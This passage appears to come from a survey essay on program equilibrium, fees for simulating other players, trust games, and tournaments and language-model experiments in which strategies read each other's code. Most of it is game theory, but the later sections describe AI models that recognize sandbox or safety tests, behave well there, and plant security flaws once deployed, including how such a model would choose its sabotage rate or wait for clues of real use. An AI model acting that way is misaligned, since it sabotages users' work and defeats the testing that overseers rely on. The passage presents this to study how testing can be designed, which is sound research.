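In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) suggested that this repeated simulation was wasteful, and Oesterheld largely agreed. He said a clever compiler could analyze the two programs first. If it detected two grounded FairBots, it could determine that the chain would end in cooperation and skip the simulations. This would avoid nearly all the computation, but only against programs the compiler could analyze.

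### Paying for each run

None of these papers deducts a fee for simulation, so the calculations here are new. Suppose a player pays c for every program it simulates, including simulations inside simulations. The real program runs for free. Two grounded FairBots then each get

3 − c(1/e − 1).

With a fee c of 0.01, each program's payoff is 2.91 when e is 0.1, but only 2.01 when e is 0.01. The programs do better than mutual defection as long as c is below 2e/(1 − e), which is about 0.22 when e is 0.1 and 0.02 when e is 0.01.

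An unconditional cooperator gets 3 from grounded FairBot without running any simulations, so two grounded FairBots are not an equilibrium at any positive fee. Players can free-ride on inspection as before, but now they can do it gradually by raising e. If one player raises e from 0.1 to 0.2 and the other stays at 0.1, the first player's average number of simulations falls from 9 to about 5.4. Both players still always cooperate, so the first player loses nothing. The first player keeps saving by raising e until e = 1, when the program is an unconditional cooperator and the other player does best by defecting.

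Simulation also changes which opponents take the most work to check. A proof-searching program may do the most work when it meets a defector, but grounded FairBot does the most when it meets another grounded FairBot. It needs only one run to check a defector or an unconditional cooperator, because neither runs anything itself.

This makes the earlier mixture of three types much worse. With a flat fee of 0.01 per meeting, 1 per cent of the population were defectors. With a fee of 0.01 per simulation and e at 0.1, about 6 per cent are defectors, 40 per cent are unconditional cooperators and 54 per cent are grounded FairBots, and everyone gets 2.82. Lowering e to 0.01 raises defectors to 41 per cent and cuts the payoff to 1.78. Grounded FairBots are then harder to exploit, but the fees are so high that checking is worthwhile only when defectors are common.

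### Testing whether the other program checks

Grounded FairBot can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a copy of itself, because both cooperate when it runs them. To tell them apart, it needs to run its opponent against an unconditional defector and check whether the opponent still cooperates, which is a version of PrudentBot's second test.

Running an opponent once against a defector isn't enough to show that it never checks, because grounded FairBot itself cooperates with a defector with probability e. A program could keep the first rule but otherwise run this test before simulating its opponent in the usual way, and defect if the opponent cooperates with the defector. When two copies of this program meet, each program in the chain of simulations may wrongly conclude that the next one never checks, and one such mistake can turn the real action into a defection. With e at 0.1, the copies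 cooperate only about 53 per cent of the time.

The remedy is to repeat the test and defect only if the opponent cooperates with the defector k times in a row. The probability that one copy cooperates with another, y, then satisfies

y = e + (1 − e)(1 − eᵏ)y.

Two tests raise it to about 92 per cent and three to about 99 per cent. The program can stop testing as soon as its opponent defects, so most copies need only one test at each level.

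Even then, another program can recognize the test. The forum post describes how to do this by running the opponent with an empty input in place of a program. A program that never looks at its opponent still returns an action, while one that tries to read or run its opponent usually causes an error. A free-rider can use one short run like this to identify the unconditional defector, defect against it, and cooperate with everyone else, which passes the test without the long chain of simulations. PrudentBot had the same weakness, since a text recognizer that needs little computation could pass its second test.

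Oesterheld also gives a reason to be careful about exploiting unconditional cooperators. A player might choose at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, and each later program simulates its opponent playing against the previous program on the list, then copies the opponent's move. An opponent that defects against the first program gets a payoff of 5, but the second program copies that defection. So a program that seems to meet an unconditional cooperator may be inside a simulation that will determine how the real opponent treats it. Oesterheld thinks this matters more against someone who knows the theory than in a tournament, where many entrants submit programs that don't work.

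### Three players and a growing tree

With three players, a natural design is for each program to simulate both of the others. But each simulation would then start two more with probability 1 − e, so the simulations would form a tree instead of a chain. Cooper and colleagues show that when e is below 1/2, this tree may never stop growing. The probability that it stops is e/(1 − e), which is only 11 per cent when e is 0.1.

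Simulating one other player is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives every player 1, including itself, and a defector keeps 2. Each program cooperates without simulating anyone with probability e, and otherwise simulates one other player at random and copies its action. If one player defects, the defection can spread to the others, so nobody gains by deviating if e is at most 1/3.

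This doesn't work when the players have to punish one particular player. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1's only way to punish one of them is to transfer 3 from that player to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3, so player 1 needs to simulate both to know which one to punish.

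Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1:

1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below e. This count, T, is its time step.
2. If T is zero, it acts without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise, it simulates every program, including itself, at each earlier time step. It does this by removing numbers from the start of the list that it passes to them.
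4. It then chooses its action based on the whole history of simulated actions.

Every branch now ends at the same number on the list. The programs act as if they were playing a repeated game that ends with probability e after each round and in which only the last round is real. A program can't tell whether the round it is playing is the last one, so it has to behave well in all of them. Because it sees the full history, it can also use strategies that grounded FairBot can't, such as the grim strategy.

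This scheme can take a huge amount of computation unless the programs store their results. With three players and T = 9, each program would make 262,143 simulation calls, of which only 27 are different. When e is below 1/2, the average running time is infinite without storage, but storing results makes it finite and polynomial in 1/e, provided that choosing an action from the history is reasonably quick.

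With shared randomness and a small enough e, Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem for any number of players. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) had earlier used a shared device to stop simulations with more than two players. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) have the players watch a single simulation of their situation together, with further simulations nested inside it. This game too is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, and the players need only one shared set of simulations.

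Players without a trusted source of random numbers could each write a random seed into their program, and the programs would combine the seeds, as Fortnow's programs combined their coin tosses. But a finite seed can produce only a finite list, so there would be a highest possible time step. A program that could detect it was on that step could safely defect because nobody would be simulating it, just as a player can safely defect in a known last round. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make this step too hard to find.

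### What private randomness can't achieve

If each program has only its own random numbers, two programs that simulate the same opponent may get different results. Cooper and colleagues use a game between three pirates with 30 gold pieces to show why this matters. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A single defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, but this stops a defector only if two pirates do it, and everyone then gets 9.

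Suppose the programs normally cooperate, but pirate 1 submits one that defects three quarters of the time. It bases this choice on a random number that stays the same throughout any one set of simulations. Each of the other two pirates therefore has a three-quarters chance of seeing pirate 1 defect, but what each one sees is independent of what the other sees and of what pirate 1 actually does. The other two both hire lawyers only 9 times in 16, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they defect in response instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Either way, pirate 1 gets more than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

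Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only through simulation, however elaborate, cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates. The proof excludes programs that punish others by deliberately running forever. Tennenholtz's exact-match programs can sustain full cooperation because both other pirates are certain to notice any change in pirate 1's text and can hire lawyers together.

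The folk theorem needs only private randomness when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one from each player's action, because it then makes no difference whether the punishers act at the same time. The game in which player 1 could transfer 3 between the others has payoffs of this kind, and cooperation in it is an equilibrium if e is below 1/6.

### When players choose different methods

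Two players who write their programs independently may choose different ways of checking. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* considers four programs: grounded FairBot, DUPOC, PrudentBot, and the program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. With one adjustment to PrudentBot, every pair cooperates, and every pair is an equilibrium when checking is free and e is small enough.

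Grounded FairBot and DUPOC cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, much as two proof-searching FairBots do. If there were a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates, DUPOC would cooperate, and grounded FairBot would then cooperate too, either by chance or by copying DUPOC. The theorem therefore implies that such a proof exists.

PrudentBot needs the adjustment because it requires proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector, and grounded FairBot defects against one only with probability 1 − e. The adjusted version accepts an opponent that defects against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ. The two cooperate if θ is at most 1 − e; otherwise PrudentBot defects. With e at 0.1, PrudentBot's average payoff is then 1.4 and grounded FairBot's is 0.9, even though both were designed to cooperate.

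The exact-match program is incompatible with all four. This is a strong reason for players who haven't agreed on a method to prefer a program that responds to behavior. With such a program, they don't need to agree on a text, or even on whether to use proofs or simulations, although a cautious program may still have to allow for the other program's random moves.

These results ignore limits on proof length. Barasz and colleagues added a comment to their paper in 2021 saying that nobody had yet proved versions of their results for bounded programs. Critch's theorem covers two bounded DUPOCs, but the question is still open for PrudentBot.

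The results also ignore the cost of checking, which can fall on both players when their methods differ. To simulate DUPOC, grounded FairBot has to run DUPOC's proof search. If each search costs 0.2 and e is 0.1, grounded FairBot pays 0.18 on average for a search that its partner also pays for. Either player could avoid this cost by switching to an unconditional cooperator, and the other program would still cooperate.

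## Paying to simulate a partner in a trust game

When two players can each check the other, either can save the fee by cooperating without checking. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík and colleagues study a simpler case in which only one player can simulate the other. She decides whether to pay for the simulation, and the other player can't tell whether she did.

### Alice and Bobble

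Their leading example is the one mentioned earlier, in which Alice can pay $7,000 for a sandbox test of an AI assistant before trusting it with her savings of $100,000. Bobble, the company that makes the assistant, has already instructed it to cooperate or to defect. A cooperative assistant earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. A treacherous one pretends to malfunction and takes the savings and the profit. Alice can also walk out. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

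| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Alice's highest possible payoff is 25, which she gets when her partner cooperates, so she has no reason to exploit a cooperative partner. Simulating her partner can therefore help her, whereas predicting a partner's move is no use in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

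Without the bottom row, Bobble never does worse by defecting. Alice expects it to defect and walks out, and both get 0.

If Alice always simulates, Bobble always cooperates. She then learns nothing new from the simulation, and would do better to trust blindly and keep the 7. If she always trusts blindly, Bobble takes the 150. So in any equilibrium in which Alice simulates, both players have to randomize.

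Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice's expected payoffs are:

- 25 − 125d if she trusts blindly
- 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates and trusts only a cooperative assistant

These are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Alice would stop simulating if Bobble defected less often, and would always simulate if it defected more often, in which case Bobble would stop defecting.

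Bobble gets 25 for cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. For defecting it gets 150 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates. If she simulates with probability s, the two choices are equally good when

150(1 − s) = 25,

so s is 5/6. Alice then expects 16.25 and Bobble expects 25, which is better for both than the 0 they would get if she walked out.

Together, Alice and Bobble make 41.25 of the 50 available. Fees account for about 5.83 of the missing 8.75, and the other 2.92 is lost on deals that Alice calls off after catching Bobble. Theft moves money from Alice to Bobble without reducing the total, and it happens in only about 1.2 per cent of cases.

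### How high the fee can go

With a fee of c, Bobble defects with probability c/100 and Alice expects 25 − 1.25c. Her expected payoff reaches 0 when c is 20, and above that she would rather walk out. In the published version of the paper, Kovařík and colleagues plot this equilibrium against the fee. The equilibrium ends at the same point in their plot, with Bobble cooperating 80 per cent of the time.

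| Fee | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 83% | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 83% | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | Never | At least 20% | 0 | 0 |

This limit also follows from the value of information. When the probability d that Bobble defects is below 20 per cent, an uninformed Alice would trust it. A simulation then saves her 100 whenever it reveals a defector, so it is worth 100d on average. When d is above 20 per cent, an uninformed Alice would walk out. A simulation then helps only when it reveals a cooperative assistant, and it is worth 25(1 − d) on average. The value peaks at 20, when d is 20 per cent, so nobody would pay more than 20 for a simulation.

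Walking out remains an equilibrium at any simulation fee. If Bobble defects at least 72 per cent of the time, a simulation isn't worth 7 to Alice, because it would usually confirm that she should leave. She then walks out without simulating, so Bobble gains nothing by defecting less often. The option to simulate makes a better equilibrium possible but doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it.

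### Cheaper checks, but no more of them

Alice simulates equally often whether the fee is 1 or 15, because her frequency has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and stealing, and Bobble doesn't pay the fee. Her frequency does depend on how much Bobble gains from theft. If theft brought Bobble 75 instead of 150, she would simulate two thirds of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in any two-player game with finitely many actions. If one player simulates sometimes but not always, the value of the information equals the fee, because she would always simulate if the value were higher and never simulate if it were lower.

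They also show that a finite number of breakpoints divide the range of possible fees into intervals. Within an interval, an equilibrium can adjust to a change in the fee while the simulator's strategy stays the same and the other player's probabilities change linearly, as Bobble's do. The trust game's breakpoints are 0 and 20, but the number of breakpoints can grow exponentially with the number of actions. A game with ten actions for each player can have about a thousand.

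As a result, small changes in the fee usually don't matter to the simulated player. If a simulation cost 30, Bobble would spend money to make its code easier to analyze, since a fee below 20 could raise its payoff from 0 to 25. But lowering the fee from 15 to 5 would benefit only Alice.

If Bobble went further and made the fee negative by paying Alice to simulate, she would always simulate and Bobble would always cooperate. In a later paper, Kovařík and co-authors doubt that this would work in practice, because Alice could put in less than full effort and keep part of the subsidy.

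Economists have found the same problem in games where one player moves first. In the standard model of two competing firms, the leader gains by producing a large amount, because the follower sees this and cuts back. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that if the follower must pay even a small amount to see the leader's choice, the payoffs are the same as if the choice were hidden. A follower who correctly expects the leader's output has no reason to pay to see it, so the leader goes unobserved and no longer gains by producing so much.

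In the trust game, Bobble's occasional defections prevent this by giving Alice a reason to simulate Bobble. Morgan and Vardy report that the leader's advantage also returns if the players are not fully rational. Presumably the leader's mistakes make it worthwhile to check the leader's move.

### When simulation helps both players

A game is a generalized trust game if both players would do better than in any of its equilibria when the second player could openly commit to an action and the first could respond. The Alice and Bobble game qualifies, since Bobble would commit to cooperating and both would get 25. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't, because the other player would exploit a commitment to cooperate.

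Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every generalized trust game, a low enough fee creates an equilibrium with some simulation that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game. The theorem excludes games where the first player has several equally good replies and the choice among them matters to the second player. In the equilibrium they construct, the first player sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts without simulating. The second player usually takes the action it would choose if it could commit openly, and occasionally takes a tempting alternative. As the fee falls, the second player takes the alternative less often, and the payoffs approach those under open commitment.

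### When cheap simulation does harm

Outside trust games, simulation can help one player at the other's expense. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first 1, and otherwise the first pays the second 1. Without simulation, the first player loses 0.8 on average. If she can simulate the second player, she wins every time, so she should be willing to pay up to 1.8 to do it. The second player then loses 1 instead of gaining 0.8. In any game where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can't make the simulator worse off or the other player better off.

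The simulator can also be the one who suffers, even though nobody forces her to simulate. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, in which Row can simulate Column:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for Column whatever Row does, so Row plays Down and gets 2. If Row might simulate, Column can do better with Right, because a simulating Row will see it and reply with Up. With a fee of 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which Column plays Right 90 per cent of the time, while Row simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up. Row's payoff drops from 2 to 0.9, and Column's rises from 1 to 2. The original equilibrium also remains, but it disappears if somebody subsidizes simulation. Being able to simulate can also hurt a player in Chicken, because a driver who is known to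 look first will swerve.

In another example, cheap simulation harms both players. Two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second then protects his share with a random four-letter password. If the first guesses it, she can steal his money, raising her payoff to 200 and leaving him with −10, but a wrong guess sends her to jail. With 456,976 possible passwords, she doesn't try. But if she can simulate him for less than 100, she can learn the password and profit from stealing. He foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

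Kovařík and colleagues combine these ideas in a game that works best at an intermediate fee. Alice and Bob can each decline to play. If they go ahead, Bob chooses between two activities:

- A rigged guessing game, in which Alice almost certainly pays him 150. If she simulates him, she guesses his number and he pays her 150.
- A joint project, which earns them 100 each. If Alice simulates Bob, she can steal his password and get 200, leaving him with nothing.

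If simulation is impossible, Alice declines because Bob would choose the guessing game. If simulation is free, Bob declines because he would lose money in the guessing game and get nothing from the project. A fee of 101 is low enough to make simulation worthwhile against the guessing game but slightly too high to justify simulating Bob to steal the password. At that fee, there is an equilibrium in which Alice simulates a quarter of the time and Bob chooses the guessing game about once in 200. The paper gives 1 in 400, but its payoffs imply 1 in 200. Alice averages 98.75 and Bob 75. By the same calculation, this kind of equilibrium exists for fees between 100 and 180.

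It may be hard to tell whether making agents easier to inspect will help them. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, no fast method is likely to exist for deciding whether simulation creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium without it. But in typical games, where no two payoffs are equal, every equilibrium can be found quickly once the simulation fee is low enough, because each player then mixes between at most two actions.

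### A partner who tosses coins

So far, simulating a partner has revealed exactly what it will do, including the result of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that simulation reveals only the probability of each action. For example, if the partner plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the simulator learns those probabilities but not which move the partner will make.

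The fee destroys the good equilibrium in the trust game. Bobble can submit an assistant that cooperates 80 per cent of the time and otherwise steals. By the time Alice learns this, she has already paid the fee. Trusting the assistant gives her an average of 0, the same as walking out, and if it were slightly more reliable, trusting it would be strictly better. So she trusts it, and Bobble averages 50. But Alice gains nothing to cover her fee, so she doesn't simulate in the first place and walks out instead.

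Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting, this kind of simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players. Their proof assumes that Alice always makes her best choice after she simulates. If she could commit to walking out on any assistant that ever steals, Bobble could not take advantage of her in this way.

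Simulation can still help if Alice has a safer way to cooperate. In their example she can trust Bob's robot fully, trust it partially or walk out. Her payoff again comes first:

| | Full trust | Partial trust | Walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Bob would like a robot that defects as often as possible without losing Alice's full trust. She switches to partial trust when

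20q − 100(1 − q) < 10q − 25(1 − q),

where q is the robot's chance of cooperating. That happens when q falls below 75/85, or about 88 per cent. At this point Alice still averages 5.9, so she has something to gain from the deal.

With a fee of 2, Bob submits the 88 per cent robot 92 times in 100 and a robot that always defects the other eight times. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses partial trust. Her average payoff after the fee is about 3.4, and Bob's is about 17.2. This arrangement fails once the fee exceeds about 4.8.

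Simulation can also help when players must agree on one of several projects but prefer different ones. Bob's robot then usually chooses Alice's favorite project but sometimes insists on Bob's, and Alice can simulate it to learn which one to choose.

Unpredictable randomness helps when cooperation depends on privacy. In the password example, the simulator would learn only that the password is random, so the two could still do business. Kovařík and colleagues show that in some games, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if it reveals only the probabilities of each action, but not if it reveals the exact action.

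### Checking a trusted partner now and then

Alice has to check Bobble five times in six because Bobble loses only one deal if it is caught. If the two expected to deal with each other many times, Bobble could lose all the later deals too if it were caught once, so Alice could check much less often.

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, study this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player can give up 1 to provide the other with 2. They argue that checking what a partner did is often costly, especially online or when the partner is a machine whose workings the user can't see. Tit for tat has to pay for a check in every round. Their alternative, which can be called a trusting cooperator, works as follows:

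1. It begins as tit for tat and checks every round.
2. Once its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, it cooperates without checking in most rounds, but still checks with probability 0.25.
3. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit for tat.

They also include a false friend, which plays tit for tat until it has earned trust and then always defects. The rest of the population either always cooperates or always defects.

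Suppose a game lasts 50 rounds and each check costs 0.25. Two tit-for-tat players each spend 12.5 on checks and keep 37.5. Two trusting cooperators each spend about 3.7 and keep 46.3. A false friend can exploit a trusting cooperator for only about four rounds before a check exposes it, and ends up with roughly 10.

In simulations of a population of 100, trusting cooperators were the most common type when a check cost between 0 and about 0.3. At higher costs, unconditional defectors took over. Having the trust-based strategies available still raised overall cooperation, even when a check cost almost as much as cooperating.

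Checking less often saves money but gives false friends longer to exploit the checker. Han and colleagues found that an intermediate rate of checking was best, unless checking was free, in which case it was best to check every time. Their payoff formulas imply that in a 50-round game where each check costs 0.25, a false friend among trusting cooperators does better than the cooperators if they check less than about once in 29 rounds. If checks are cheap and the trusting players check too rarely, adding trust-based strategies leaves the population with less cooperation than tit for tat would have achieved without them.

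Han and colleagues also varied the stakes by multiplying the game's payoffs while keeping the cost of a check the same. When interactions averaged 20 rounds, trusting cooperators did best at medium stakes. At very low stakes, unconditional defectors did best because checking cost too much relative to the gains from cooperation. At very high stakes, false friends took over because so few rounds could not make up for the profit from one betrayal. Trust survived at higher stakes when interactions were longer.

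Assuming that the false friend knows exactly when its partner will relax makes trust look weaker than it might be, since in practice the false friend might have to spend something to find out. The assumption that a check always reveals the truth has the opposite effect.

Occasional checking also reduces free-riding on inspection without ending it. An unconditional cooperator that meets trusting cooperators gets 50 over the whole game, 3.7 more than they get when playing each other. Against tit-for-tat players, its advantage would be 12.5.

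### If the partner recognizes the test

Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that their model relies on strong assumptions. Unlike in the case of programs that simulate each other, only one player can simulate, and the simulation is always right. The agent that Alice tests must be the one she later deals with, but Bobble could show her fake code or change the real code afterward. Bobble might also refuse to share its code to protect trade secrets. Most importantly, the assistant must not be able to tell the sandbox from a real interaction.

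A small change to the trust game shows how much depends on this last assumption. The calculation is new. Suppose a treacherous assistant recognizes the sandbox with probability ρ and behaves well there. To keep Bobble from always defecting, Alice must now simulate with probability

(5/6)/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is 0.1, Alice has to simulate about 93 per cent of the time, and with a fee of 7 her payoff falls from 16.25 to about 15.3. If ρ is more than 1/6, Bobble averages more than 25 by defecting even if Alice simulates every time, so her only sensible choice is to walk out. Making simulation free wouldn't change this, because Bobble would still recognize the test too often.

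*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines the same weakness in safety tests for AI systems. The paper compares it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily ran cleaner. In one example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it sees no sabotage, uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant whose goal is to plant security flaws once it is in use, and which can always recognize a test, behaves perfectly in all 1,000 tests, so the company learns nothing about what it will do later.

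If the assistant can't tell tests from real work at all, it has to use the same probability of sabotage in both. If it gains nothing from honest work, its best choice is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws. Testing therefore catches most such assistants and limits how much the others sabotage.

If an assistant can only sometimes tell tests from real use, more tests may or may not help the company catch it. Suppose it sometimes sees a clue that could appear only in real use. If such clues are common enough, it can behave well until it sees one before sabotaging anything. It then passes every test, however many the company runs. If clues are instead common in tests but rare in real use, the absence of a clue suggests that the situation is real. The assistant may then risk sabotage, and more tests can help to catch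 it.

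## Tournaments and language-model experiments with readable code

The designers of FairBot and PrudentBot proved that they behave as intended, and Danielson wrote the programs in his tournaments himself. Programs that strangers write to a deadline are less reliable. Some misinterpret their opponents' code, and others never read it. In the few experiments where people or language models wrote the strategies, players paid no fee for inspecting each other. These experiments show how much and how well players inspect each other when inspection is free, but not whether conditional cooperation would continue if inspection carried a fee.

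### Twenty-one programs in Scheme

In 2013 Alex Mennen, a member of the internet forum LessWrong, organized a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with a prize of half a bitcoin, then worth about $50. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a language that makes it fairly easy for one program to run another or take it apart. Each program played every other program once, and in each match it received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0.

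If a program crashed or ran out of time, the tournament scored it as if it had cooperated and scored its opponent as if the program had defected. Against a defector, a program that failed to finish therefore got 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting.

Mennen published the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013). The top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. Margaret Sy won by defecting about 80 per cent of the time, and the next two programs in effect tossed a fair coin. This made luck important, so one reader ran the whole tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

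| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with unconditional cooperators, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Ran its opponents, but in practice always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, about 80 per cent of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Ran its opponents and looked for signs that they were doing the same | 34 | 34.4 |
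| So8res | Ran its opponents, with many special cases | 33 | 32.9 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |

The two programs that did best in the reruns defected against almost every opponent, though one of them did so unintentionally. Its author, selbram, wanted it to cooperate with programs that seriously simulated their opponents, and expected it to meet many of them. Hardly any other entry passed the program's test, so it never cooperated in the original tournament.

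### Misreading an opponent and not bothering to look

selbram's original score implies that seven opponents cooperated with this accidental defector. According to a commenter who checked their code, five of the seven would have cooperated with a plain defector too. Three of those five were the CooperateBots, which never look at their opponents. Another was SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, which only searched its opponent's code for certain words and came last. The author of a different entry noticed that it cooperated with a defector and defected against itself, but didn't bother to change it.

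Other entrants put in real effort, but their programs failed. nshepperd's variation on PrudentBot crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's standard command for running code. HonoreDB's program ran its opponent twice against a disguised defector and defected if the opponent cooperated both times. Simulating programs can use this repeated test to recognize unconditional cooperators, but HonoreDB had to cut the program down at the last minute because of bugs. It still cooperated with selbram's defector.

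I think the biggest burden on entrants was the time they spent programming before the tournament began. One CooperateBot's author had tried many of the strategies under discussion in a Python simulation, where unconditional cooperation did fairly well. The author didn't know Scheme well enough to write the more complex programs in time. A short program may well have been the sensible choice for a small chance of winning $50.

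The CooperateBots' average of 26.1 means that about 13 of their 20 opponents cooperated with them. This is surprising, since each of those opponents could have scored 3 instead of 2 by defecting. One reason is that some entrants expected opponents to judge their programs by how they treated unconditional cooperators. Mennen's sample program cooperated only with opponents that would cooperate with a particular CooperateBot. Another entrant announced a program with a similar rule but submitted one that did the opposite, defecting against opponents that cooperated with CooperateBots. Quinn wrote a program that cooperated with the CooperateBots, hoping to trick opponents that used a test like Mennen's.

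Programs that cooperated without checking did appear in the tournament, and they benefited from other programs' tests, but they finished near the bottom. BloodyShrimp's program was the best of the long programs that ran their opponents and sometimes cooperated. It averaged about 0.4 more per game than a CooperateBot, so a fee of more than about 0.4 per opponent would have cancelled its advantage. Even with no fee, selbram's program beat it by defecting. Too many entries cooperated with defectors for conditional cooperation to be the best policy. It might do better against opponents that inspect more carefully. Commenters expected the random programs to do badly in a second tournament because they would be easy to detect.

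### Making inspection expensive

Quinn's program had a nine-second delay, so an opponent could simulate it once within the ten-second limit but not twice. HonoreDB's program tried to simulate it more than once, ran out of time and scored 0.

Quinn reasoned that anyone who ran the program twice would see that it defected and would defect in return, leaving both players with 1 point. The delay would reduce the opponent's score to 0 without changing Quinn's. This is attractive only in a tournament with a prize for first place, since a player in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma gains nothing by lowering the other's payoff. The delay may even have lowered Quinn's score, because HonoreDB's program cooperated with selbram's defector and might have cooperated with Quinn's too without the delay, giving Quinn 3 points instead of 1.

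The delay probably didn't decide the ranking. It could take at most 1 point from a defecting opponent, while average scores in the reruns differed by up to 13 points. Several of the simulating programs also had timers that let them stop simulating and defect. Quinn gained much more from defecting than from the delay, and would have averaged 3 points more by also defecting against the CooperateBots.

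But if players had to pay for running time, the delay would matter more. In the trust game, Bobble could gain by making its code quicker to simulate, because Alice would otherwise walk out. A defector gains by making its code slower to inspect if its opponents respond by cooperating without checking. Opponents can protect themselves by treating a slow program as a defector, but they will then also reject honest programs that take a long time to run.

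### How well language models read strategies

Language models could remove much of the programming work that held back the entrants in 2013. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can understand a strategy from its code. They took 239 Python programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The models answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. In a harder version, the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

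| Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning | After reasoning, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (January 2025) | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 80.1% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | Always reasons | 87.6% | 84.2% |

Disguising the names reduced the models' accuracy only slightly, so they were relying mostly on the logic of the programs. They made significantly more mistakes on programs that acted partly at random. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are better treated as a minimum for the best current models.

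This test covers only the first of the two questions Danielson's reciprocal cooperator has to ask. A model can use it to determine whether a program will cooperate with a cooperator, but not whether the program would also cooperate with a defector. Tit for tat and an unconditional cooperator therefore both pass. The test is enough for a conditional cooperator, but an agent meant to discourage free-riding also needs the answer to the second question.

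The researchers didn't penalize the models for reasoning, but its value can be estimated from Gauthier's problem. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, everyone is equally accurate, and judgments are independent. At an accuracy of 79.7 per cent, a constrained maximizer gets about 1.78 under the standard payoffs and a defector gets 1.41. Reading would therefore be worth up to 0.37 per meeting to someone who would otherwise defect. At 40.2 per cent, defectors do better even with no penalty for reading. These estimates assume that accuracy on a benchmark of repeated-game strategies carries over to one-shot meetings, where an opponent may be trying to mislead the reader.

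### When language models write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. At each of ten stages, an agent read its opponent's previous program and the history of play, described a new strategy in words and wrote it in Python. The two programs then played ten rounds, each receiving the other's current code as an input. Inspection could therefore happen both when the agent wrote its program and when the program ran.

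Each agent had one of three instructions: maximize its payoff, maximize its payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or deceive where it helped. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid picking up colored coins. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points.

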